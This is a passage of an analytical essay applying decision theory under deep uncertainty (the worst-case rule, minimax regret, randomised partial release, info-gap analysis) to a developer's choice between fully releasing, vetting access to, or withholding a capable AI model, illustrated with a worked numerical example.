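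An upper bound is easier to agree on than a best estimate. One expert may think q is 0.5% and another 3%, but both can accept that it is below 4%. A good safety record won't establish the bound, because rejecting a figure of 4% at the usual 95% confidence level would take 74 years without an attack, with the same model and the same attackers. The developer therefore has to defend the bound with arguments about what attackers can do and what the model adds.

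### When the loss has no upper limit

In the mixture formula, an unlimited maximum loss makes the worst expected loss infinite for any ε above zero. In the running example, vetted access is better than withholding until q reaches 4% if the loss is 10,000 units, but only until q reaches 0.04% if the loss is a million. As the loss grows without limit, this break-even point falls to zero, and the developer withholds the model if there is any chance of an attack.

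The expected-loss rule has the same difficulty. Phillips-Robins illustrates it with climate change. By one estimate, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide has a 5% chance of warming the planet by more than five degrees. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about six degrees. If they follow a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extreme results are much more common, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's preferences, such tails make the expected loss infinite, so society should give up almost all its income to avoid the danger.

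Phillips-Robins replies that the loss can be no greater than human extinction, and that it is implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. But the answer then depends heavily on how bad extinction is taken to be. The legal scholar Richard Posner put its cost at $600 trillion or more. If one unit in the running example were worth $1 million, a $600 trillion loss would be 600 million units, and withholding would be better than vetted access whenever q was above about one in 1.5 million. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show q to be below that.

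### When the rule is reasonable

The worst-case rule is not sensible for every choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of two options, one that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Following the rule means choosing the first to avoid the 5, which seems far too cautious unless outcomes below 6 would be terrible.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called the worst-case rule "a rule of thumb" for special circumstances and listed three conditions that favour it. The chooser can't estimate the probabilities or has very little confidence in them, cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options.

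The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions in 2006 to defend a precautionary principle for environmental policy. His example is a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One ends with either $100 or being shot, and the other with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. He added that the threats must be realistic, so that a far-fetched disaster can't determine the choice.

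The condition about probabilities is fairly easy to meet for a highly capable attacker, although a developer who can give a range already knows something about the probability. Sunstein considers a disaster with a probability somewhere between 0.02% and 0.05%. Every value in that range is small, yet a strict worst-case rule could still require a regulator to eliminate the danger at great cost. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of the rule is more moderate because it uses averages. In the running example, with an upper bound of 0.05%, the lowest average result of full release is 95, so the developer would choose full release.

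The condition about gains is much harder to meet. One interpretation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the economist Jonathan Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. That may be true of a pandemic, but giving up the benefits of an AI model can also leave people in danger. Defenders have used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws, for example, and it would be strange to say that society cares little about that benefit. The condition is easier to meet when a capability has few legitimate users, or when the choice is between full release and vetted access and vetted users supply most of the benefit.

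Who receives the gains also matters. The philosopher Simon Caney has argued that the benefits of risking catastrophic climate change go almost entirely to the people taking the risk, while others bear the harm. Similarly, an AI developer earns revenue from a release, but most of the victims of an attack would be outsiders. The developer's interest in the gains is therefore a poor test of whether they justify the risk.

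A ruinous attack clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but averages can hide this. With a range of 0 to 5%, the worst average for vetted access is −10, which looks trivial but includes a 0.5% yearly chance of losing 10,000 units. A developer who could survive many bad years might accept that average. One who couldn't accept the attack whatever the benefits would need to consider the outcome itself instead of the average, as in Wald's version of the rule.

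The requirement that threats be realistic is the most disputed. Phillips-Robins argues that it reintroduces probabilities. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Setting such thresholds requires numbers, and once people have them, they might as well use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The philosopher David Resnik instead proposes judging a threat's plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and whether the explanation is coherent.

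Resnik's approach seems workable for deciding which attackers belong on the list. A developer can ask whether groups of this kind have existed, whether they have tried anything similar, and whether the model supplies something they lacked, all without assigning a probability. But the developer still has to estimate q for each attacker, because the choice between vetted access and withholding depends on whether q is above or below 4%. Phillips-Robins's objection is strongest on this point.

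Some critics reject the attempt to reduce precaution to one rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. Past applications also give reason for caution. Gardiner thought the principle suited genetically modified crops, and Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power, but Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

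### The argument for applying it to AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) calls AI a "prime example" of a technology that warrants the worst-case rule. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, had argued that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of extinction risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could only roughly estimate, including pandemics and climate change, and that waiting for exact figures could mean acting too late.

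Tokson's argument still depends on probabilities, because it requires a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. As evidence of that risk, Tokson cites a survey and reports that most AI experts in it put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Tokson also suggests estimating the risk by multiplying the chances of its separate steps, such as building AI that exceeds human abilities and failing to align it with human goals.

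The policy Tokson supports, a proposed California law called SB 1047, is also milder than a strict worst-case rule might require. It would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the innovation likely to be lost outweighed the harm prevented. The article gives a good reason not to treat an unquantified risk as zero, but it is less helpful to a developer choosing between vetted access and withholding, since both are precautions.

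### What precaution can cost

Sunstein's main worries about the rule are that eliminating the worst case may be very expensive, sacrifice enormous benefits, or create new dangers.

The worst-case rule is most expensive when there are many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards of unknown probability, and less severe ones with up to a 90% chance of happening. Under the rule, the society might spend everything on the first potential catastrophe and have nothing left for the more predictable dangers. An AI company could make the same mistake by withholding twenty capabilities, each worth 100 units a year, because someone has imagined a ruinous use for each.

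Large benefits disappear from the calculation when they are uncertain. Suppose full release might lead to a medical discovery worth 5,000 units, but nobody knows how likely that is and it may well not happen. In the worst case there is no discovery, so with an upper bound of 3% the worst result of full release is still −200. The developer would get the same answer if the discovery were worth 5 million. Sunstein calls such possibilities "miracles" and thinks regulators should consider the best cases as well as the worst.

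Withholding can also be dangerous. Suppose defenders with vetted access would fix a flaw that attackers could otherwise exploit without the model. Let the yearly probability of that attack be r, between 0 and 1%, with a loss of 10,000 units. Withholding could then cause an average loss of up to 100 units a year. If q is between 0 and 5%, the worst result for vetted access is still −10, so vetted access is now the better choice under the worst-case rule.

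That answer depends on how the developer writes down the payoffs. The running example sets withholding at 0 and measures the other options against it. On that scale, preventing the attack counts as a benefit of vetted access worth 10,000r, and in the worst case r is 0. The worst result is then −10 for vetted access and 0 for withholding, so the rule favours withholding, even though the facts haven't changed. A developer who uses the worst-case rule should therefore count all the harm that could occur under each option, including withholding, and not just changes from a baseline.

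Critics have also argued that it is impossible to take precautions against every risk, because both acting and not acting can be dangerous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that most precautionary principles apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That is a fair reply, but the developer still has to work out whether releasing or withholding the capability is more dangerous.

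Sunstein suggests asking two questions before using the worst-case rule, namely how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the chooser loses by avoiding it. People can often give rough answers without knowing any probabilities, as long as they can say how much better or worse one outcome is than another.

These questions have different answers for two decisions in the running example. With a range of 0 to 5%, moving from full release to vetted access improves the worst average by 390 units and gives up at most 60, which is a strong case for precaution. Moving from vetted access to withholding improves the worst average by only 10 units and gives up as much as 40. Both moves follow from the worst-case rule, but the second is much harder to justify unless a 0.5% chance of the attack is itself unacceptable.

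Sunstein also describes experiments on distributing goods, in which most people preferred the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. A developer could similarly rule out any option with a worst average below −50, then choose whichever remaining option seems best on average. With a range of 0 to 5%, this would rule out full release but not vetted access.

### The case for using probabilities anyway

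Phillips-Robins argues that governments should apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks, and that deep uncertainty is "an incoherent concept" in practical policymaking. People have to make decisions even if they refuse to bet on unlikely events. Someone who takes the subway to work is acting as if an attack that day is very unlikely, whether or not they would state a probability. By the same argument, a developer who chooses vetted access in the running example is acting as if the average q is between 0.67% and 4%.

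Sunstein accepts that choices can reveal such beliefs but denies that this makes the beliefs reliable. An observer could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars and strangers, but the dogs may have no idea what the risks are. A developer's choice also reveals only a range of values for q, and someone else could make the same choice for different reasons. Nobody can avoid taking a position on q, but that position may have no evidence behind it.

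Phillips-Robins also repeats a common complaint that the worst-case rule is infinitely cautious. In the example, the rule would reject a drug that would probably save thousands of lives because it has a 0.001% chance of a serious problem that the trials missed. Sunstein replies that this kind of objection assumes the probabilities are known, when the rule is meant for cases in which they aren't. The drug example makes this assumption by putting the chance of a serious problem at 0.001%.

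Even so, Phillips-Robins doesn't recommend trusting the numbers completely, because an analysis of extreme risks can depend on a tiny, doubtful probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Officials should therefore write a separate explanation of why the policy makes sense, and be suspicious if only the calculation supports it. This is good advice for developers too. Experts can examine the claim that a large organisation could use the model to complete a step at which similar groups have failed before, even if they can't agree on q.

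### Weighing two kinds of mistake

A regulator can wrongly block a harmless technology or wrongly allow a harmful one. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that moderate versions of both principles ask regulators to consider the losses from both mistakes. The weak precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. The weak innovation principle holds that regulators should take full account of what society loses when they block an innovation.

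The stronger versions of the precautionary and innovation principles conflict. One form of the precautionary principle would ban an activity until science shows that the damage won't occur, while one form of the innovation principle would allow new technologies by default. Kaivanto attributes the conflict to values that people refuse to trade off against anything else, which in effect means treating one of the mistakes as infinitely bad.

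Kaivanto's model for the moderate versions comes from signal detection theory, which studies how to act on noisy evidence. It uses the ratio

(probability of harmless × cost of wrongly blocking) ÷ (probability of harmful × cost of wrongly allowing).

A very low ratio gives a red light, meaning that the regulator should intervene now. A very high ratio gives a green light. A ratio in between gives an amber light, meaning that the regulator should wait and monitor. The boundaries depend on how well the available evidence can distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones.

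In the running example, suppose the only options are full release and withholding. Wrongly blocking the model causes a loss of 100 units, and wrongly allowing it causes a loss of 9,900 after subtracting the benefit. At q = 1%, the ratio of the expected loss from blocking to the expected loss from allowing is (0.99 × 100) ÷ (0.01 × 9,900) = 1. The ratio falls to about 0.2 at q = 5% and rises to about 10 at q = 0.1%, so the regulator still needs a value for q.

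When the evidence can't distinguish harmful from harmless at all, Kaivanto's amber zone disappears, so any ratio below 1 gives a red light and any above 1 gives a green light. A release decision may be close to this case, because testing an AI model reveals little about who would use it. In that case, Kaivanto's model gives the same answer as the break-even probability of 1%, and people with slightly different estimates of q will demand opposite policies.

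Kaivanto suggests limiting the scale of a new technology while regulators learn about it, for example through a "regulatory sandbox", where companies test products for a limited time under supervision. Keeping the scale small prevents either mistake from causing too much harm, which keeps the decision in the amber zone. Vetted access works in a similar way, although one stolen account could still be enough for a ruinous attack.

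Kaivanto doesn't think the model works for general-purpose AI as a whole, because nobody can list all its possible uses and the consequences of getting each one wrong. A single capability, such as finding software flaws, is a better fit because its main uses and misuses are easier to list. A trial with vetted users can also show how much defenders gain from it. But a trial with no attacks would be weak evidence about q, because a patient attacker could wait for the full release.

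## Choosing by minimax regret

With a range of 0 to 5% for q, a developer who follows the worst-case rule withholds the model. If no attacker is interested, withholding gives up 100 units a year, a loss the worst-case rule does not count. Minimax regret counts the loss from being too cautious as well as from being too bold.

### Calculating the regrets

For each value of q, the developer finds the best payoff and subtracts each option's payoff from it to get that option's regret. The developer then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

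| Attack probability (q) | Best payoff | Regret: full release | Regret: vetted access | Regret: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (full release) | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1% | 30 (vetted access) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 3% | 10 (vetted access) | 210 | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 0 (withhold) | 400 | 10 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | | **400** | **60** | **100** |

The choice is vetted access.

To find an option's largest regret, the developer only needs to check the two ends of the range of q. The gap between any two options' payoffs changes by a fixed amount for each percentage point of q, so it is a straight line on a graph. An option's regret at each q is the highest of several such lines. The slope of the resulting graph never decreases as q rises, so its highest point is always at one end. If the payoffs curved, the developer would have to check the whole range.

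If q is between 0 and 5%, vetted access is at most 60 units a year worse than the best option. The economist Charles Manski (2024), in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, gives this kind of bound as the main attraction of minimax regret, which he has applied to medical treatment, vaccination and climate policy. The bound also means that a developer who would otherwise choose vetted access can gain at most 60 units a year from research, even if it reveals q exactly.

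Manski notes that minimax regret and the worst-case rule agree when the best achievable payoff is the same in every state. In the running example, the best payoff is 0 whenever q is at least 4%. For ranges of q that start at 0, minimax regret is more permissive, as the upper bounds in this table show.

| Choice | Upper bound under the worst-case rule | Upper bound under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
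| Full release | Below 0.67% | Below 1.33% |
| Vetted access | 0.67% to 4% | 1.33% to 14% |
| Withhold | Above 4% | Above 14% |

These limits depend on exposure staying at 10%. If exposure were 28%, vetted access would yield −100 at q = 5%, and its largest regret would equal that of withholding. If exposure were any higher, the developer would withhold the model even if q ranged only from 0 to 5%.

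### Choosing between two options

Suppose the developer can't check users, so the only options are full release and withholding. They break even at q = 1%. Releasing is a mistake if q is higher than that, and withholding is a mistake if q is lower. Either mistake loses 100 units for each percentage point between q and the break-even probability. The largest regrets are therefore

- full release: 10,000 × (upper bound − 1%)
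- withholding: 10,000 × (1% − lower bound).

Full release has the smaller one if

(lower bound + upper bound) ÷ 2 < 1%.

The developer releases the model if the midpoint of the probability range is below the break-even probability. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) sets out the same rule for a doctor who can either monitor a patient or treat aggressively. The doctor knows only that the probability of illness lies between two bounds, and should treat aggressively if their midpoint is above the probability at which the two options are equally good.

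If the probability range starts at 0, minimax regret allows release when the upper bound is up to 2%, compared with 1% under the worst-case rule. At an upper bound of 1.5%, releasing loses at most 50 units, while withholding gives up as much as 100, so minimax regret favors release. The worst-case rule favors withholding because it considers only the possible 50-unit loss.

### The even-odds problem

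The midpoint of the range is also the average q for someone who thinks every value in the range is equally likely. So although minimax regret is meant for people who have no probabilities, a developer who uses it to choose between two options makes the same choice as one who adopts the even-odds assumption that Sunstein criticised as arbitrary.

The two rules no longer agree when there are more options. If the probability ranges from 0 to 10% and all three options are available, giving equal weight to the two ends of the range produces an average of 5%. The expected-loss rule then favours withholding, while minimax regret favours vetted access.

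"Even odds" can also mean different things. For a range of 0.01% to 5%, spreading the probability evenly over the values gives an average of 2.5%, while spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude gives about 0.8%. If the only options are full release and withholding, a developer would withhold the model at 2.5% but release it at 0.8%. Minimax regret always leads to withholding in this example, because the regrets are the same however the developer describes the range.

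Some statisticians respond that the expected-loss rule would also produce any undominated choice under some set of probabilities, so people might as well begin with probabilities. Manski replies that this mathematical result doesn't help anyone decide which probabilities to use. That is a fair reply, but a practical worry remains that the midpoint gives both ends of the range equal influence, even if good evidence supports one and only a far-fetched story about a state agency supports the other.

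Dominitz and Manski's 2026 paper offers a remedy in which the decision-maker gives each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, describing how firmly the state belongs in the range. Each regret is then multiplied by the degree for its state. Suppose a developer sets the degree at 1 for q = 0 and q = 1%, 0.2 for q = 3%, and 0.1 for q = 5%. The largest weighted regret is 42 for full release, 60 for vetted access and 100 for withholding, so the developer chooses full release.

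Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to one, so a developer can raise one without lowering the others. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision-makers can use them. A reviewer might reasonably ask why the weight for a state agency is 0.1 and not 0.3, and the developer may find that question as hard to answer as the original one about q.

### Releasing to only some users

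The options so far have each applied to everyone. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, considers a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. The planner normally gives everyone the same treatment under the expected-loss and worst-case rules, but always divides the population under minimax regret with two treatments if either might be better.

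The share that receives treatment B is

M(B) ÷ [M(A) + M(B)],

where M(B) is the most by which B could beat A, and M(A) is the most by which A could beat B.

Let B be full release and A be withholding, with a range that starts at 0. Release does best at q = 0, where it wins by the whole benefit. Withholding does best at the upper bound, where it wins by (upper bound × loss) − benefit. When these are added together, the benefit cancels out, so

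share released = benefit ÷ (upper bound × loss).

With an upper bound of 3%, the share is 100 ÷ (0.03 × 10,000), or one third. If q is 0, the developer gives up two thirds of the 100 units, or about 67. If q is 3%, the developer loses a third of 200 units, also about 67. The largest regret is therefore about 67, compared with 100 for withholding and 200 for full release.

Manski compares this strategy to investing in several assets to avoid losing everything on one. Dividing the population also produces evidence, because the planner can compare the two groups and adjust the share in the next period.

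The formula assumes that the benefit and the danger both shrink in proportion to the share. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) states the condition behind this, that treating one person has no effect on anyone else. This is often reasonable for a drug that treats a non-infectious disease, but it is a poor assumption for a highly capable attacker, who may need only one account to harm millions of people.

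Such an attacker can also apply many times. Suppose the developer admits a random third of applicants and the attacker submits ten applications under different names. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. The developer then gets a third of the benefit but still faces nearly all of the danger. At q = 3%, the payoff is about −261, which is worse than the −200 from full release.

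Vaccination is a closer comparison than ordinary medical treatment. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, points out that vaccinating some people also protects others, and that a trial shows the size of this effect only at the vaccination rate it used. Similarly, if a developer wants to admit a third of users, a trial with 1% wouldn't show how much danger remains at the larger share.

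Vetted access does better than a lottery because its checks are meant to keep attackers out. In the running example, it keeps 40% of the benefit and only 10% of the danger. When the probability of highly capable attackers ranges from 0 to 3% and all three options are available, vetted access has a largest regret of 60. Admitting a random third of applicants would have a largest regret of 77, even if the danger fell in proportion.

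The developer could instead roll a die and release the model to everyone with probability one third. This avoids the problem of the single account, because either everybody has access or nobody does, but it removes the protection of dividing the population. If q is 3% and the roll leads to release, the average loss is the full 200. Few regulators would accept a die roll as the reason for releasing the model.

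Unequal treatment also raises a question of fairness. Manski reports that people who accept diversified investments often object to diversifying how humans are treated. Everyone has the same chance before the lottery, but afterwards one hospital might have a tool for finding flaws in its systems while a similar hospital has none. Manski represents this objection as a fixed penalty for treating people differently. In the one-third example, a penalty above 33 units would make withholding better than the lottery.

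### Randomising when there is some evidence

A developer may have some evidence about how a full release would turn out, perhaps from a trial with vetted users. The trial can measure the benefit to defenders, but more trial data won't show what an attacker would do after a full release. Montiel Olea and colleagues study decisions with this kind of gap in the evidence. In their main example, a government has trial results from other countries and wants to know whether a policy would work at home.

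The simplest version has two sources of error. The estimate has a standard error, σ, which shrinks as the trial grows. The true effect may also differ from what the trial measures by up to k, however large the trial is.

If k is less than about 1.25σ, the minimax regret rule is to adopt the policy if the estimated effect is positive and reject it if it is negative. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) concludes that it is best to ignore a gap this small. If k is larger, there are infinitely many optimal rules, and all those within a broad class of sensible rules randomise for some trial results.

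For example, suppose a developer estimates from a trial that full release would be worth 50 units a year more than withholding, with a standard error of 20. The developer thinks that attackers absent from the trial could make this estimate wrong by up to 150 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from −100 to 200 before allowing for sampling error. Since 150 is far above 25, the developer has to randomise. Under two of the optimal rules, the developer would release to about two thirds of users. If the estimate were 150 instead, the developer would release to everyone under one rule and to about 90% under the other.

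Montiel Olea and colleagues see this disagreement as a practical problem, because officials could choose different policies using the same data and criterion. They suggest the optimal rule that randomises least. Under this rule, the share rises steadily with the estimate, and the decision-maker randomises only when the estimated range for the true effect includes both gains and losses.

Other criteria help little in this setting. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no rule for using the data is dominated, however eccentric. They also show that the worst-case rule typically means keeping the status quo regardless of the data. A developer who follows that rule, and for whom withholding is the status quo, would therefore have no reason to run a trial.

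Minimax regret can also lead people to ignore data. According to the survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), if the gap is large enough compared with the possible effects, an optimal choice is to ignore the trial and treat exactly half the population. This is close to the even-odds assumption, and a developer may make a similar choice if the evidence provides almost no information about attackers.

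Randomising limits how far a developer can steer a regulator by choosing which evidence to supply. *Identification Design* (2025) examines decision-makers who minimise regret using evidence that someone else selects. It finds that the person selecting the evidence can make any option a solution if the decision-makers always pick a single option, but not if they are willing to randomise.

In the two-option version of the running example, a developer who persuades a regulator to lower the upper bound from 2.1% to 1.9% changes the decision from withholding to full release. Under the fractional formula, the same change only raises the share released from 48% to 53%. But the regulator can't use that formula if the attacker needs only one account.

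### Changing the list of options

The main objection to minimax regret is menu dependence, which means that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. The running example shows this with a probability range of 0 to 10%.

| Options available | Largest regret: full release | Largest regret: vetted access | Largest regret: withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
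| Vetted access and withholding | – | 60 | 40 | Withhold |
| All three | 900 | 60 | 100 | Vetted access |

If vetted access and withholding are the only options, withholding is the better choice. Its largest regret is 40 units, the most vetted access could have earned, while the largest regret of vetted access is 60. Adding full release as an option raises the largest regret of withholding to 100 but leaves that of vetted access at 60, so vetted access becomes the better choice. Full release is not chosen because its own largest regret is 900.

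The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option shouldn't affect the choice among the rest. Manski recalls the economist Ken Binmore declaring at a 2009 conference that the objection meant "Death to minimax regret".

The numbers support the critics. Vetted access is 40 units better than withholding if q is 0 and 60 units worse if q is 10%. Adding full release as an option changes neither difference, yet it reverses the choice between the two.

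The objection can be stated formally using axioms, which are conditions that a consistent set of choices should meet. Savage proposed the regret rule in 1951, but the axioms he published in 1954 conflict with it. The first axiom requires a person to have one ranking of all possible options, so the order of two options can't depend on whether a third is available. Anyone who obeys all the axioms acts as if maximising an average under some set of probabilities.

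Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, used axioms to compare several rules for choosing without probabilities. Two of his conditions are especially relevant here.

- **New options:** adding an option shouldn't change the ranking of the existing ones.
- **Equal additions:** adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state shouldn't change the ranking.

The worst-case rule meets the condition on new options but fails the one on equal additions. That failure is why its answer changed earlier when the developer counted a prevented attack as a benefit of vetted access instead of a loss from withholding. Minimax regret meets the condition on equal additions but fails the one on new options. An equal addition cancels out when the developer subtracts one payoff from another to calculate regret, so the choice of baseline makes no difference.

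A rule that meets both conditions, ranks every option, respects dominance and ignores the labels on the states must give every state equal weight. This is the even-odds assumption, and it makes the answer depend on how finely someone divides the states. The earlier list of attackers had values for q of 0, 1%, 3% and 5%, which average 2.25%. Splitting "no attacker" into "no such group exists" and "a group exists but isn't interested" lowers the average to 1.8%, even without any new evidence.

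Axioms of this kind don't determine how much weight to give catastrophes either. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms lead to the worst-case rule only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores those bad states can satisfy the same axioms. They find that the case for minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way.

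Defenders of minimax regret question whether menu dependence is a fault. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that we can't condemn a rule for breaking an axiom without looking at the context of the decision. Manski says that a planner needs to choose well from the options that exist, not consistently across hypothetical lists of options, and that menu dependence doesn't lead the planner to choose a dominated option. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) goes further and treats menu dependence as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the person has no settled probabilities.

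Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker axiom, used in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), under which adding options that are never strictly best in any state doesn't change the choice among the others. Adding full release can change that choice because it is the best option whenever q is below 0.67%, but adding a form of release that always did worse than full release could not.

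These replies show that menu dependence needn't lead to a bad decision, but they don't establish which options the developer should list. Someone could therefore manipulate the decision by changing the list. With a probability range of 0 to 20%, the largest regret is 100 for withholding and 160 for vetted access, so the developer withholds the model. Now suppose someone adds a subsidised release that would bring a benefit of 200 with the same danger as full release. The largest regret rises to 200 for withholding but stays at 160 for vetted access, so the developer chooses vetted access instead.

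A reviewer should therefore check that the developer could adopt every option on the list, and ideally repeat the calculation without any that have no chance of being chosen. In the running example, leaving out full release changes the choice between vetted access and withholding only when the upper bound is between 8% and 14%. With a range of 0 to 5%, vetted access has the lowest maximum regret either way.

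The same check applies to existing uses of regret in AI safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares each rule with the best rule in a fixed grid, so a different grid could change the recommendation.

### Very large losses and benefits

Minimax regret doesn't solve the problem of enormous losses. The largest regret of withholding stays at 100 however bad an attack would be, while the regret of any form of release grows with the loss. If the loss were a million units instead of 10,000, the developer could choose vetted access only if the upper bound on the probability were 0.14% or less. For the loss of 600 million units discussed earlier, the limit would be about one in 430,000. These limits are 3.5 times higher than under the worst-case rule, but they also fall towards zero as the loss grows.

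The result changes if withholding can end in disaster too. Return to the flaw that defenders would fix if they had access to the model, where r, the yearly probability of an attack through it, is between 0 and 1%. Suppose either form of release would prevent that attack. If both kinds of attack cause a loss of a million units and q is between 0 and 5%, the largest regrets are

- full release: 49,900
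- vetted access: 4,960
- withholding: 10,100.

The developer now chooses vetted access, even though the loss is a hundred times larger than in the running example. At this scale the ordinary benefits of 100 and 40 hardly matter. The choice between vetted access and withholding depends almost entirely on whether a tenth of the upper bound for q exceeds the upper bound for r. Here the two values are 0.5% and 1%. The developer therefore has a motive to exaggerate the upper bound for r, and has to defend it as carefully as the one for q.

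Large benefits can have just as much influence. A possible medical discovery made no difference under the worst-case rule, however valuable it might be, but it can determine the choice under minimax regret. Suppose the range is 0 to 5% and full release might lead to a discovery that neither vetted access nor withholding would produce. If the discovery would be worth more than 340 units, the largest regret of vetted access rises above 400, and the developer chooses full release. Nobody has to show that the discovery is likely, only that it belongs on the list of possible states. The requirement that threats be realistic should therefore also apply to benefits.

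The list may omit states that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski propose adding one unlisted state, giving it a degree of membership, and setting a limit on how much better one option could be than another in that state. Suppose an unforeseen attacker could make vetted access up to 500 units worse than withholding, and the developer gives this state a membership of 0.3. The weighted regret of vetted access is then 150, compared with 100 for withholding, so the developer withholds the model.

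Dominitz and Manski use this method to express a version of the precautionary principle, in which one option is safe and the other is open to unpleasant surprises. The conclusion depends on only one option being open to such surprises. If withholding could also turn out 500 units worse than vetted access, because of an unforeseen attack that the model would have helped to stop, both options would have a weighted regret of 150 and the developer would have no reason to prefer either.

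## Measuring how wrong an estimate may be: info-gap analysis

The worst-case rule and minimax regret both need an upper bound for q. A developer who can't justify one may still have a rough estimate. Info-gap analysis starts from that estimate and measures how wrong it could be before each option stops being acceptable. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method from work on mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. The "gap" is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide well.

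### A guess, growing sets and a requirement

The analysis has three parts, which Ben-Haim (2001) sets out in general form in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*. The first is a best guess. Suppose the developer's guess for q is 0.5%.

The second is a family of nested sets around the guess, whose size is set by a number h. Here each set contains the values that differ from the guess by at most h times the guess, excluding any below zero. With a guess of 0.5%, the set contains only 0.5% at h = 0 and runs from 0 to 1% at h = 1. The analyst doesn't have to specify how large h really is.

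The third part is a minimum requirement, such as a yearly payoff of at least −20. An option's robustness is the largest h at which it meets the requirement for every value in the set:

robustness = max {h : lowest payoff in the set ≥ requirement}.

Payoffs fall as q rises, so only the upper end of the set matters. If a net loss of 20 is tolerable, full release is acceptable up to q = 1.2%, where 100 − 10,000q = −20. That is 2.4 times the guess, so h = 1.4. Vetted access is acceptable up to q = 6%, where 40 − 1,000q = −20. That is 12 times the guess, so h = 11.

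Ben-Haim lets the analyst judge whether a given robustness is large enough. A figure of 11 is hard to judge on its own, so it helps to convert it back into a value of q. In the earlier list of attackers, 1.2% covers the small group (1%) but not the large organisation (3%), while 6% covers even the state agency (5%).

Opportuneness, the counterpart of robustness for good surprises, is the smallest h at which some value in the set would bring a specified windfall, so lower is better. Full release brings a windfall of 80 units only if q is 0.2% or less, which gives h = 0.6. Vetted access can never yield more than 40, so its opportuneness value is infinite. Ben-Haim expects most people to rank options by robustness and use opportuneness only for fine-tuning.

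### How the requirement changes the ranking

The two forms of release change places as the developer asks for more.

| Required payoff | Robustness: full release | Robustness: vetted access | Robustness: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.4 | 11 | Unlimited |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | Unlimited |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5 | Fails |
| 33.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Fails |
| 35 | 0.3 | 0 | Fails |
| 50 | 0 | Fails | Fails |

If the guess is right, full release yields 50 and vetted access yields 35. A developer who requires 35 therefore has no margin for error with vetted access and a small one with full release. But as q rises, the payoff of full release falls ten times as fast as that of vetted access, so lowering the requirement adds more margin to vetted access. The two options are equally robust at a requirement of 33.3, which both meet up to the break-even probability of q = 0.67%.

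The bottom row illustrates one of Ben-Haim's main points. A developer who insists on 50, the best payoff the guess predicts, has no robustness, because the payoff will fall below 50 if the guess underestimates q by any amount.

Ben-Haim calls the change of ranking a preference reversal and, in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), treats it as a sensible feature, since the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. That seems fair when the requirement comes from outside, such as a regulator's limit on losses, but less so when the developer picks it. Ben-Haim (2001) notes that people often settle the requirement and the choice together, going back and forth between them. A developer who wants full release could keep revising the requirement this way until it reached 35, and a reviewer should then ask why a net gain of 34 would count as failure.

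Withholding yields 0 whatever q is, so it meets any requirement of 0 or less at every h. A developer who could tolerate a loss of 20 and wanted the most robust option would therefore withhold the model. The figures of 1.4 and 11 help only in choosing between the two forms of release. Release can be the most robust option only if the developer requires some gain. With a requirement of 10, for example, vetted access is the most robust option.

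This result also assumes that withholding is safe. Suppose, as before, that withholding leaves open a flaw that defenders with either form of access would have fixed. If we guess that the yearly probability of an attack through that flaw is 0.1%, withholding loses 10 units when the guess is correct and 20 at h = 1. If the tolerable loss is 20, withholding has a robustness of 1, the lowest of the three options.
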